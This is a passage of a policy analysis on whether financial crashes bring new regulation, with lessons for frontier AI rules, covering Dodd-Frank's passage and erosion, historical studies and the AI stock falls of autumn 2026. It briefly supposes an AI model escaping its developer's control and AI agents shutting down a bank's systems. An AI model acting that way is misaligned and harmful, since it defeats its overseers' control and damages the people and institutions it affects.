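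Sponsors had to make late concessions to pass the bill. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that they dropped a planned $19 billion fee on large banks and hedge funds the day before the House vote to win support in the Senate. They raised money instead by ending new commitments from the rescue fund and increasing what banks pay for deposit insurance. The House passed the final version by 237 to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Only three Republican senators voted for it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Senate passes sweeping financial overhaul legislation* describes their votes as pivotal. One Democrat, Russ Feingold, voted against it because he thought it too weak.

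The Act had four parts that bear most on AI:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over consumer protection from several other agencies, and could write rules for mortgages, credit cards and student loans.
- Banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision, including tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. A new council of regulators could also place other financial companies under the Federal Reserve if their failure might endanger the whole system.
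- Many derivatives had to go through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller, collects collateral from both, and pays if one of them defaults. The insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of protection against mortgage losses without setting aside enough money to pay, under the exemptions that Congress granted in 2000.
- The Volcker rule, named after a former Federal Reserve chairman, barred banks from trading for their own profit and from owning hedge funds.

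### What failed at the height of public anger

The most ambitious proposals did badly. An amendment from Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman would have barred any bank from holding more than 10% of the country's deposits or having other liabilities above 2% of GDP, about $300 billion at the time. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup would all have had to shrink. The Senate rejected the amendment by 61 votes to 33 on 6 May 2010, a few hours after the Dow fell almost 1,000 points and partly recovered within minutes.

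More than two dozen Democrats voted against the cap. The Treasury also opposed it, arguing that a bank's risks depend more on what it does than on its size. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 51 to 45 against letting bankruptcy judges reduce what homeowners owed on their mortgages. Public anger helped pass a law but did not determine which remedies the law included. The administration and the committee chairmen preferred to supervise large banks rather than break them up.

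The final Act only stopped mergers that would give one company more than 10% of the financial industry's liabilities. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had already grown during the rescue by buying failing rivals. Ramzanali points out that the largest banks are now bigger than before 2008, which is one reason for the advice to plan structural reforms in advance.

Better planning would help but would not remove the opposition that defeated Brown and Kaufman. Ramzanali's plan to separate AI developers from data centres would face similar resistance. So would a limit on compute, which would also be a simple number and restrict the largest companies most. A new agency or compulsory tests would be more like the measures that passed in 2010.

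### The consumer bureau's head start

Elizabeth Warren proposed the consumer bureau in the summer of 2007, in an article for the journal *Democracy*. She argued that a federal agency would keep a toaster off the market if one in five burst into flames, but no agency would block a mortgage that was just as likely to make a family lose its home. By the time Congress took up the idea, Warren was in Washington, leading the panel that oversaw the bank rescue.

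This supports Ramzanali's advice to prepare early, but other ideas were just as ready and still failed. The Glass-Steagall Act gave Congress a complete model for separating commercial from investment banks, but the Senate never voted on an amendment to bring it back. The bureau had an advantage because it moved powers between agencies without breaking up any company, but car dealers still won an exemption from its supervision.

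### What the government demanded of the carmakers

The loans to General Motors (GM) and Chrysler are a better test of whether a government can attach conditions to a rescue. In December 2008 the House passed a bill to lend the companies $14 billion, but the Senate blocked it. President George W. Bush then lent them $17.4 billion from the bank rescue fund.

The loans to the carmakers came with much stricter terms than the money given to banks. Each company had until 31 March 2009 to show that it could survive. The targets included cutting its unsecured debt by two-thirds and bringing wages into line with those at foreign carmakers' US factories. The government also restricted executives' pay and made the companies give up their private jets.

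On 30 March Obama rejected both companies' plans. The administration made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign, and gave GM 60 days and Chrysler 30 to produce better plans. Both went through bankruptcy. The Treasury took about 61% of the new GM, which closed factories and gave up brands such as Pontiac. The Italian carmaker Fiat received 20% of Chrysler and could earn another 15% in three steps. One step required Fiat to build a car in the United States that got 40 miles per gallon, which it did by early 2012.

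The government could demand so much because its threat to let the carmakers fail was believable. No private lender would finance them, and the Senate had already refused to. Officials were much more afraid of letting another big bank fail after Lehman. The government would have similar leverage over an AI developer if other companies could supply similar models, but less if officials thought the developer's failure would bring down the industry. Despite the tougher bargain, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the government lost $12 billion of the $80 billion it provided to the carmakers.

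Most of these conditions were meant to make the companies profitable again. The strongest candidate for a wider public benefit is the fuel economy agreement that Obama announced on 19 May 2009. Carmakers accepted a national standard that would raise the average for new vehicles to 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, and agreed to drop their lawsuits against state rules. Chrysler was bankrupt at the time and GM was less than two weeks from filing, so the rescue may have helped secure the agreement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

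But ten carmakers joined the agreement, including Ford, Toyota and Honda, which had not taken rescue loans. They had other reasons to accept it:

- The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases from cars.
- A law from the same year already required an average of 35 miles per gallon by 2020.
- Federal judges in Vermont and California had rejected the industry's challenges to state rules.
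- The administration was reconsidering California's request to enforce its own standard, which other states planned to copy.

Carmakers preferred one national standard to separate state ones. The rescue probably made it harder for GM and Chrysler to lead a fight against the agreement, but a similar agreement would probably have happened without the rescue. Strict state laws on AI could likewise make developers want a single federal law. The federal law would cover every developer and would not expire when a company repaid a loan.

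### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, uses the term "Regulatory Sine Curve" for the way financial rules tighten after a crisis and later loosen. They tighten quickly because an angry majority can overcome the industry, then loosen as the public turns to other matters and the industry keeps lobbying. After the South Sea Company's shares collapsed in 1720, Britain's Parliament banned companies from selling shares without a royal charter, but eventually dropped the ban. After the crash of 1929, the US Congress passed the securities laws and Glass-Steagall, which lasted about half a century before officials and Congress began to loosen them.

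Olson's theory of groups explains both halves of the curve. Banks usually win because they are few and well organised, while investors and depositors are many and scattered. In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Coffee adds that a crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the scattered majority. They stop when the issue no longer brings them credit.

The Dodd-Frank Act began to weaken much sooner than the laws of the 1930s:

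| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Regulators propose limits on bankers' bonuses, which they never adopt |
| April 2012 | The JOBS Act loosens rules for companies that sell shares to the public |
| December 2014 | Congress repeals most of a rule on banks' derivatives |
| July 2015 | The Volcker rule takes effect, five years after Congress passed it |
| May 2018 | Congress raises the threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion |
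| October 2018 | The council of regulators releases the last non-bank company from Federal Reserve supervision |

The bonus rules show how an industry can defeat a law without getting it repealed. In 2008 Citigroup lost $27.7 billion but set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses, and 124 of its staff got more than $3 million each. Congress told regulators to curb pay that encouraged dangerous risks, and banks replied that their traders would leave for hedge funds. Six agencies had to agree on the rules, and they produced drafts in 2011 and 2016. The 2016 draft would have made the top executives of the largest banks wait up to four years for 60% of their bonuses, but the Trump administration shelved the rules. A law on frontier AI would be easier to enforce if one agency had to write the rules by a fixed date.

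The JOBS Act was popular with both parties and passed the House by 380 votes to 41, less than two years after Dodd-Frank. Its supporters promised that it would help new companies hire people. It mostly weakened laws older than Dodd-Frank, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on auditing. But Coffee dates the general turn towards deregulation to the JOBS Act, which means the turn began under the president who had signed Dodd-Frank.

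The 2014 repeal was much less visible. The original rule made banks move some of their riskier derivatives into separate companies without government-insured deposits. The repeal's wording was close to a draft by Citigroup's lobbyists, and lawmakers attached it to a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. If supporters of frontier AI rules attached them to a large bill, opponents could later repeal those rules through another large bill.

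Some loosening corrected mistakes. Coffee thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, though the new one may be too high. Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds, as did Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. The removal of all four non-bank companies from the council's list by the end of 2018 is harder to judge. One of them, GE Capital, had earned its release by selling most of its lending business, which the designation was meant to encourage.

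Lawmakers who write AI rules face the same choice between a fixed threshold and an agency's judgement. Neither method protected the stricter financial rules for a decade. The $50 billion threshold lasted almost eight years because only Congress could change it. The council could release companies by a vote of its own members, after an election had changed who they were.

Coffee argues that Dodd-Frank faded so quickly because few voters understood it, the crisis had no clear villains whose behaviour the new rules targeted, and almost everyone likes easy credit. Banks could therefore argue that lighter rules would mean more loans and jobs. In Europe, reform came more slowly but governments did not reverse it, because no single election can change who runs the European Union. If Coffee is right, European rules on frontier AI would outlast American ones but take longer to arrive after a crash.

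The curve describes what happened well, but it is a poor guide to timing because the fall began after about 50 years in one case and two years in another. It also leaves out the rules that survived. Coffee says it would be an overstatement to call Dodd-Frank gutted, and most standard derivatives still go through clearing houses. One likely reason is that clearing houses earn money from the rule and would defend it. Testing companies and insurers could have a similar interest in rules that required AI developers to use their services.

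### The consumer bureau in 2025 and 2026

The consumer bureau has lost more of its power than any other institution the Act created. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published by GAO, Congress's auditor, on 1 December 2026, finds that the bureau had closed 83% of its open examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of its staff left between January 2025 and July 2026.

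The administration wanted to go further, and in April 2025 it sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 CFPB employees, which would have left about 200 (KUOW, *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*). A later plan would have cut the workforce by two-thirds, but in June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let it go ahead immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). A month later, Russell Vought, the acting director, told senators that he had found the agency "weaponized, out-of-control" and far beyond its legal mandate (Vought, *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*, 2026).

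Secure funding gave the bureau less protection than it appeared to. Congress had funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve so that lawmakers could not cut off its money in the annual budget. But in 2025 a new Congress cut the maximum the bureau could receive by almost half, and the bureau's leaders tried to stop requesting the money. One judge ruled against them in December 2025. In March 2026 a second judge called their conduct a "transparent attempt" to close the agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026). Fees have helped the board that oversees auditors survive, but they would not protect an AI regulator from a director who did not want to regulate.

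Judges could stop mass layoffs at the bureau because the law gives it duties that it cannot perform without staff. They could do much less about its decisions to drop cases, which the law leaves to the director. Congress could give an AI regulator less discretion by requiring it to test every model above a threshold before release, and could let state officials or injured people sue if the regulator did nothing.

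CFPB enforcement may increase again. Common Dreams' *Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies* (2026) quotes Warren promising that companies that cheated consumers will be investigated once Democrats take control of Congress. Rebuilding an agency is easier than creating one because its legal powers are still in force.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

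The comparison holds in several ways:

- Both industries are complex, so officials depend on the companies for information.
- Both can argue that strict rules would cost jobs and growth, and AI companies can add that China would benefit.
- In both cases a few large companies have much to gain from weakening the rules, while the people whom the rules protect are scattered.
- Preventing a rare disaster has few natural supporters. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan", because even groups that represent investors may oppose limits on lending. Frontier AI safety has a similar problem, since nobody can point to the disasters that it prevents.

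It breaks in others:

- Banks can fail within days if depositors panic. AI companies hold no deposits, so a government would have more time to bargain with them.
- Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress when Dodd-Frank passed. After January 2027 they will control Congress, but Trump could veto their bills for two more years.
- Many voters disliked AI before any crash, whereas few had thought about derivatives before 2008.
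- Banks' basic business changed little while Congress wrote Dodd-Frank. Frontier models could change a great deal in 22 months, even if an investment bust slowed them down.

The most important difference is that an AI crash would not result from the dangers that frontier AI rules address. Reckless mortgages and derivatives caused the losses of 2008, so people who lost their homes or jobs had an obvious reason to want both regulated. In an AI crash, people would lose jobs and savings because companies had borrowed and built too much. Frontier AI rules address other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A law could do everything to prevent another crash and still leave those dangers unaddressed.

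Laws passed after a crisis sometimes cover activities that did not cause it. Coffee concedes that the trading banned by the Volcker rule did not cause the 2008 crash, but defends the ban on the grounds that the next crash will come from somewhere unexpected. The same argument could support frontier AI rules, but the Volcker rule still addressed bank losses, which Congress had set out to prevent.

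A closer precedent is a section of Dodd-Frank on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours. It required companies to disclose whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that might have funded armed groups. The section had nothing to do with the financial crisis. Senators from both parties had introduced a similar bill in 2009, and they got a version of it into Dodd-Frank. It cost the banks nothing, so the law's most powerful opponents had no reason to fight it. A court later struck down part of the requirement.

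A rule requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities might pass in a similar way if it already had sponsors in both parties. A limit on compute would be much harder to pass, because it would threaten the companies that Congress was trying to help. Because the limit would do nothing for people who had lost money, negotiators could also easily drop it to win the last few votes, as they did with the $19 billion fee.

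The mismatch would largely disappear if a dangerous model caused the crash. Suppose AI agents shut down a large bank's systems, courts held the developer liable, and investors sold AI shares because they expected more such lawsuits. Voters would have lost money to the danger that frontier AI rules are meant to reduce, much as they lost money to bad mortgages in 2008. But the accident would also be a warning shot, and it might lead to new rules even if share prices recovered.

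## Do downturns usually bring more rules or fewer?

The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts are famous because Congress passed them, so they cannot show how often a downturn leads to new rules. Researchers who have compared many downturns find that governments usually tighten financial rules after a financial crisis, though often only slightly. The record is mixed for rules on risks unrelated to the downturn, and governments have often delayed the expensive ones.

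### Three hundred years of share-price crashes

The legal historian Stuart Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, found that crashes played a large part in bringing about new rules on share and bond trading in England and the United States. Every English rule on securities trading in the eighteenth century, and every proposal for one, came soon after a sustained fall in prices. New York's law of 1792 followed a crash that year, and the federal securities laws of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929. New technology did not seem to matter, since no burst of regulation followed when traders quickly adopted faster ships, the telegraph and the telephone.

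Banner's explanation is that many people have always suspected that share dealing is a kind of gambling or fraud. While prices rise, too many others are making money for that suspicion to become law. When prices fall, those people stop defending the market and some become critics. After a crash, people who oppose AI rules because they own AI shares could similarly change their minds. But the old suspicion and the resulting laws were about trading.

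Banner calls the link "just a general trend, not an absolute rule", and he mostly starts from the laws and looks back for crashes before them. Suppose a country has 20 crashes and five major laws, four of which come right after a crash. Then 80% of the laws followed a crash, but only 20% of the crashes led to a law. Anyone planning to use a crash needs the second figure. Banner's dates for eighteenth-century England give a rough idea of it. Prices fell in six periods, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after five of them. But considering a rule is much easier than passing one. The main lasting result was Sir John Barnard's Act of 1734, which restricted options and bets on falling prices.

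Two recent slumps in technology led to fewer new rules than reformers hoped. In 2022 the Nasdaq fell by a third and Meta's shares lost 64%. Early that year a Senate committee had approved two competition bills aimed at the largest technology companies, with votes from both parties, but the full Senate never voted on either. The FTX fraud also came to light that year. Prospect magazine, discussing research by Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, uses cryptocurrency as an example of how polarisation, disinformation and fragmented media can prevent a scandal from having an effect. In 2025 Congress did pass a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value, but much of the industry had campaigned for it.

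### Ten famous booms and busts

Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, uses histories of ten crises to judge whether governments loosened or tightened financial rules. The crises were the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the English panic of 1825, the Great Depression, the dot-com crash, the American crisis of 2008, and the crises in Japan, Sweden, South Korea, Ireland and Spain since 1990. In nearly every case, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and overhauled them afterwards, often creating new agencies. The party or politicians in power lost office after all but one of the crises.

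Sweden fits the pattern least well. Its response was milder, possibly because supervision had not weakened during the boom and because an unsustainable exchange rate was largely to blame.

Dagher took nine of the ten crises from a well-known list of the biggest financial bubbles, which is better than choosing crises that led to laws. Dagher included the tenth, the panic of 1825, partly because some scholars see it as a turning point in English financial history, which makes it a more questionable choice. All ten were enormous, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary market correction.

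Britain's 1720 ban on unauthorised companies complicates the idea that a crash brings more rules. Coffee counts the ban as a reaction to the South Sea crash. In Dagher's account, Parliament passed it in June, while prices were still high, because the South Sea Company wanted to stop new companies from competing for investors' money. The crash helps explain why Parliament kept the ban for a century, but not why it passed it.

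Parliament loosened banking rules after the panic of 1825. Close to 10% of English banks had failed by the end of 1826, and the public blamed the Bank of England, whose monopoly had kept other banks small. Parliament therefore allowed banks with many shareholders to open more than 65 miles from London. An AI crash could also lead to deregulation if companies persuaded voters that slow permits or conflicting state laws had caused it.

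Dagher also used World Bank surveys of banking rules from 2001 to 2011 and found that governments tightened rules more after crises that had cost the public more money. If that holds for AI, a crash that mainly hurt shareholders would cause a weaker reaction than one that required a bailout.

### Larger samples

Studies with more countries find smaller changes. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, compared the five years before and after crises in 70 countries. After a banking crisis, the governing coalition's share of the vote was more than 6 percentage points lower, against an average of 56%, and the opposition's was 8 points higher. These figures include new governments elected after the crisis, so they reflect more than voters punishing incumbents. Parliaments also became more fragmented.

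Mian and colleagues expected weaker governments to pass fewer reforms. They measured financial rules on a 21-point scale, on which a higher score means a more liberal system. Changes in the score ranged from −0.13 points after banking crises to +0.78 after currency crises. Researchers who use the scale normally count only changes of at least one point as reforms. But Mian and colleagues call their evidence of gridlock "less clear-cut". When they counted large changes in either direction, the results were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase in such changes after some kinds of crisis.

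Their scale may also hide some new rules, because stricter bank supervision raises a country's score while controls on lending lower it. If a government introduced both after a crisis, its score might not change.

Saka, Ji and De Grauwe (2020), in *Financial Policymaking After Crises*, found a clearer move towards regulation in data on 94 countries from 1973 to 2015. They allowed for each country's long-run trend and compared the five years on either side of a crisis. Financial freedom fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 (full control) to 1 (full freedom), where the average was 0.58. The scale averages seven policy areas, so this is equivalent to moving one area about a fifth of the way from full freedom to full control.

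The change occurred only in democracies, which suggests that voters demanded it. But it was almost four times larger under leaders who could not run again. Those leaders tended to control interest rates and make it harder for new banks to open. They favoured existing banks most in countries where politicians often moved into jobs in finance. Rules made after a crisis can therefore protect the industry they are supposed to restrain. Licensing rules for frontier AI might do the same if the largest developers helped to write them. President Trump cannot run again either, although an average across many countries is weak evidence about one president.

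Both studies mainly cover banking, currency and debt crises. An AI crash that hurt shareholders but left banks sound would be a different kind of event.

Scandals may predict new rules better than falling prices do. Hail, Tahoun and Wang, in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, collected more than 2,000 episodes of corporate scandal in 26 countries over more than 200 years. Between 1970 and 2015 they counted an average of 33.1 scandals and 14.7 episodes of regulation a year. Even if each episode of regulation followed a different scandal, more than half of the scandals led to no regulation.

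### Rules on risks that did not cause the downturn

All of this evidence concerns rules on finance or company conduct. Environmental and safety rules are a better comparison for frontier AI governance, because they usually address dangers that have little to do with a recession.

People may worry less about such dangers when they fear for their jobs. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, found that when unemployment rose in a US state, people there searched Google less often for "global warming". In national surveys, residents were also less likely to believe that warming was happening, or to support policies against it, when their state's unemployment was higher. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, while unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%.

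The recession may not have been the main reason belief in climate change fell. Researchers who interviewed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 found little evidence that people lost interest in climate change because they, or the places where they lived, had suffered economically. Changes in what politicians were saying explained the loss of belief better. Congress was debating a climate bill in 2009, and many Republican politicians were attacking it. Following the same people is a stronger method than comparing different groups, but it could still miss an effect that a national recession had on everyone at once.

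In a British experiment, researchers prompted some people to think about the economy before asking them about climate change. The prompt did not change their belief that humans were causing it, but it made those who thought the economy was doing badly less willing to support urgent action. After an AI crash, voters might likewise still believe that advanced AI is dangerous but want Congress to deal with jobs first.

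The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened regulation of banks, became law in July 2010. The next day, Senate Democrats gave up on a bill to limit greenhouse gases, which the House had passed by 219 votes to 212 a year earlier. Voters blamed banks for the recession, while opponents of the climate bill could argue that it would add to the job losses.

But US officials have also passed important safety laws when the economy was weak:

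| Measure | US unemployment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act and workplace safety law, December 1970 | About 6% | Passed, just after a mild recession |
| Limits on car exhaust, 1974 and 1977 | About 5% and 7% | Congress postponed them twice |
| Toy safety law, August 2008 | About 6% | Passed during the recession |
| Greenhouse gas limits, July 2010 | Over 9% | The Senate gave up |
| Food safety law, January 2011 | About 9% | Passed |
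| Stricter ozone limit, September 2011 | About 9% | Obama stopped it, citing the recovery |

The laws that passed had strong public support or followed recent harm to people. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. The toy law followed recalls of toys coated in lead paint, and the food law followed several outbreaks of food poisoning, including one from peanut products that killed nine people. Opponents of the measures that failed or came late could point to higher car and energy prices or large costs for industry. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the ozone limit would cost between $19 billion and $90 billion a year, depending on how strict it was. But the Clean Air Act was expensive too, so cost does not fully explain which measures passed.

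Recessions may also lead governments to loosen rules that they think hold back hiring. Saka and colleagues cite earlier research in which falls in growth and income seemed to prompt governments to free up trade and labour markets.

### The AI winters

AI has been through two slumps, known as the AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised, and the government cut AI funding at most universities. In the United States, the main funder of AI research was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Congress had told the department to focus on research with a direct military use, and in 1974 DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition project at Carnegie Mellon University that cost about $3 million a year.

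The second winter involved businesses as well. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, along with special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary machines could do the same work more cheaply. Many expert systems also proved expensive to maintain, and DARPA cut its spending again.

Neither slump led to significant demand for rules on AI. Few people used the technology or had lost money on it, and its failures made it look harmless. In December 1974 Congress did pass the Privacy Act, which limited how federal agencies could use personal records, but it was responding to the Watergate scandal and the growth of government databases.

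The AI winters support the fear that people stop worrying about AI when it disappoints them. But they are a poor guide to a crash caused by debt or high interest rates, because people would still be using capable models every day.

### The European Union's delay to the AI Act

The European Union (EU) delayed part of its AI law without a market crash. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Also in 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in an official report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of its regulations.

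In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify several digital laws. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes how its supporters promised to reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which was a practical reason for delay.

Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval later that month. The new law delays some duties, keeps others and adds a ban:

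| Part of the AI Act | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as machinery | Delayed from August 2027 to August 2028 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
| EU powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | In force since August 2026, as planned |
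| Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Newly banned |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that companies' duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will be the same when they finally apply. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, therefore calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only bought itself time. ALFIE, a European research project, adds in *EU AI Act implementation* that the package simplifies compliance for smaller organisations.

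Worry about growth delayed rules that applied to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. It did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). One likely reason is that those rules apply to a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, so few European businesses had to pay to comply. American lawmakers would not have that advantage, because many of the companies they would regulate are American. The ban on fake nude images passed in the same law as the delays, which again suggests that visible victims can matter more than the state of the economy.

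### The blamed cause and other risks

After a crisis, lawmakers tend to write rules on whatever people blame for it. Rules on other risks have to compete with concerns about jobs and growth, and they fare best when they cost little or when people have recently been hurt. An AI crash that people blamed on debt would therefore do little to advance frontier AI rules.

The evidence for the first half of this pattern is fairly good, since it covers several centuries and dozens of countries and comes from researchers who used different methods. The second half is harder to test, because it is easy to assume that people blamed whatever a law restricts. If Parliament had responded to the panic of 1825 by restricting small banks, that would have seemed to fit the pattern just as well. A stricter test would use polls and speeches from before each law to record whom people blamed, and then check whether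 the law matched.

The second half is more tentative because it rests on disputed opinion surveys, the EU's delay and a handful of American laws, some of which are evidence against it. Party control could explain several of the results. A count of all major safety laws passed in good and bad economic years would be much more convincing than a few memorable examples.

Relying on famous crises alone also overstates the chance of a major law, especially after a market correction that leaves banks and most jobs intact. Historians write far more about 1929 and 2008 than about 1987 or 2022, when share prices fell sharply and Congress changed little.

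## AI rules and the stock market in autumn 2026

Unlike those downturns, the US market falls of autumn 2026 hit an AI industry that many voters already wanted to restrain. But events came in the opposite order from the one Ellen had hoped for. People demanded rules on frontier AI while AI shares were rising, and the shares fell sharply two days after an election that made such rules more likely.

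### Demands for rules during the boom

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI progress. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call. AI shares slipped on 14 September, and the Nasdaq fell 0.6% to 26,186, according to CBS News. By 6 October the index had risen to a record of about 27,600.

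Politicians in Washington did little. Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the end of the month Johnson had promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

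In Kingdon's terms, people had recognised a problem and specialists had proposals, but the politicians in charge were unwilling to act. The midterm elections of 3 November did more to change that than share prices did. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the industry's campaign groups did badly.

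It is less clear how much AI contributed to the Democratic victory. CBS News' *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* said that concern about AI and data centres helped drive votes for change. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* said that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer's narrower claim is safer, because voters had many other complaints, including fuel prices that had risen after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Transformer article still said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would need Trump's signature.

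### The fall of 5 November

The day after the election, the Dow rose 3%, its biggest gain after a midterm since 1982. But shares in chipmakers and neoclouds were already falling, and on Thursday 5 November the selling spread. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%. The Nasdaq closed 11.9% below its October record, which made this a market correction.

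Most reports blamed the election for the selloff. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes investors who feared the results would end the AI boom early or slow it. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, had said on Wednesday that building data centres in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was thinking about building abroad. The technology analyst Dan Ives estimated that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800–1,000 AI data centres they planned in the country. Analysts at UBS thought pauses in construction could put about 30% of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

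Other news that day makes this explanation more convincing. Fewer Americans had filed for unemployment benefits, productivity had grown faster than economists expected, and the government's ten-year borrowing cost fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. A sudden fear of recession or higher interest rates is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall in stocks.

The pattern of losses also fits a limit on data centres, which would take sales away from the companies that supply them. The chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%, the neocloud CoreWeave 9.8%, Nvidia 9.3%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. The hyperscalers Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2–4% each, less than the S&P 500. A limit would leave them with less computing power to sell, but they would also spend less on construction, which would improve their free cash flow in the short term. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because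 suppliers' shares tend to swing more than the market, and part of the gap would have appeared on any bad day.

Investors also had older worries. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, and smaller companies were finding it harder to borrow. CoreWeave and another neocloud, Nebius, had lost at least half their value since 6 October, mostly before the election. Debt and high share prices had already made a fall likely, and the election probably set it off.

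On 5 November, investors mainly feared a limit on data-centre construction. On 14 September, calls to slow the development of frontier models had led the Nasdaq to fall about a ninth as much as it did on 5 November. The comparison is imperfect because nobody expected Congress to act on the September calls, but it suggests that investors distinguish between a vote against data centres and a demand for safer models.

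### The larger fall two weeks later

The Nasdaq then recovered some of its losses, reaching about 25,100 by 13 November. The following week it fell 10.02% and the S&P 500 fell 8.61%, according to *美股收盘* (2026), a market report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

Anthropic went public on Thursday of that week, and many investors hoped its success would revive interest in AI shares. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose from $83 at the offering to a high of $115.10 that afternoon, then fell to $88.91 by Friday's close. Nvidia had just reported strong results and raised its revenue forecast. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports about his personal conduct, and on Friday Reuters reported that the SEC was examining the company's accounting. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day and 23%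 over the week.

Interest rates contributed too. Anna Paulson, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, said on Friday that she was willing to consider raising rates at consecutive meetings. The investment manager Richard Saperstein blamed slower data-centre construction, scarcer funding and weak earnings growth at technology companies.

The votes against data centres, which Bomey mentions as one more burden on AI shares, are a much less convincing cause of this fall than of the first one. Investors had known the results for more than two weeks and had bought some of the shares back, while the news about Nvidia and interest rates was fresh. Croucher reports that Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology companies, called the combination a "perfect storm". AI shares might well have fallen steeply that week even without the election.

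### Share prices and spending in early December

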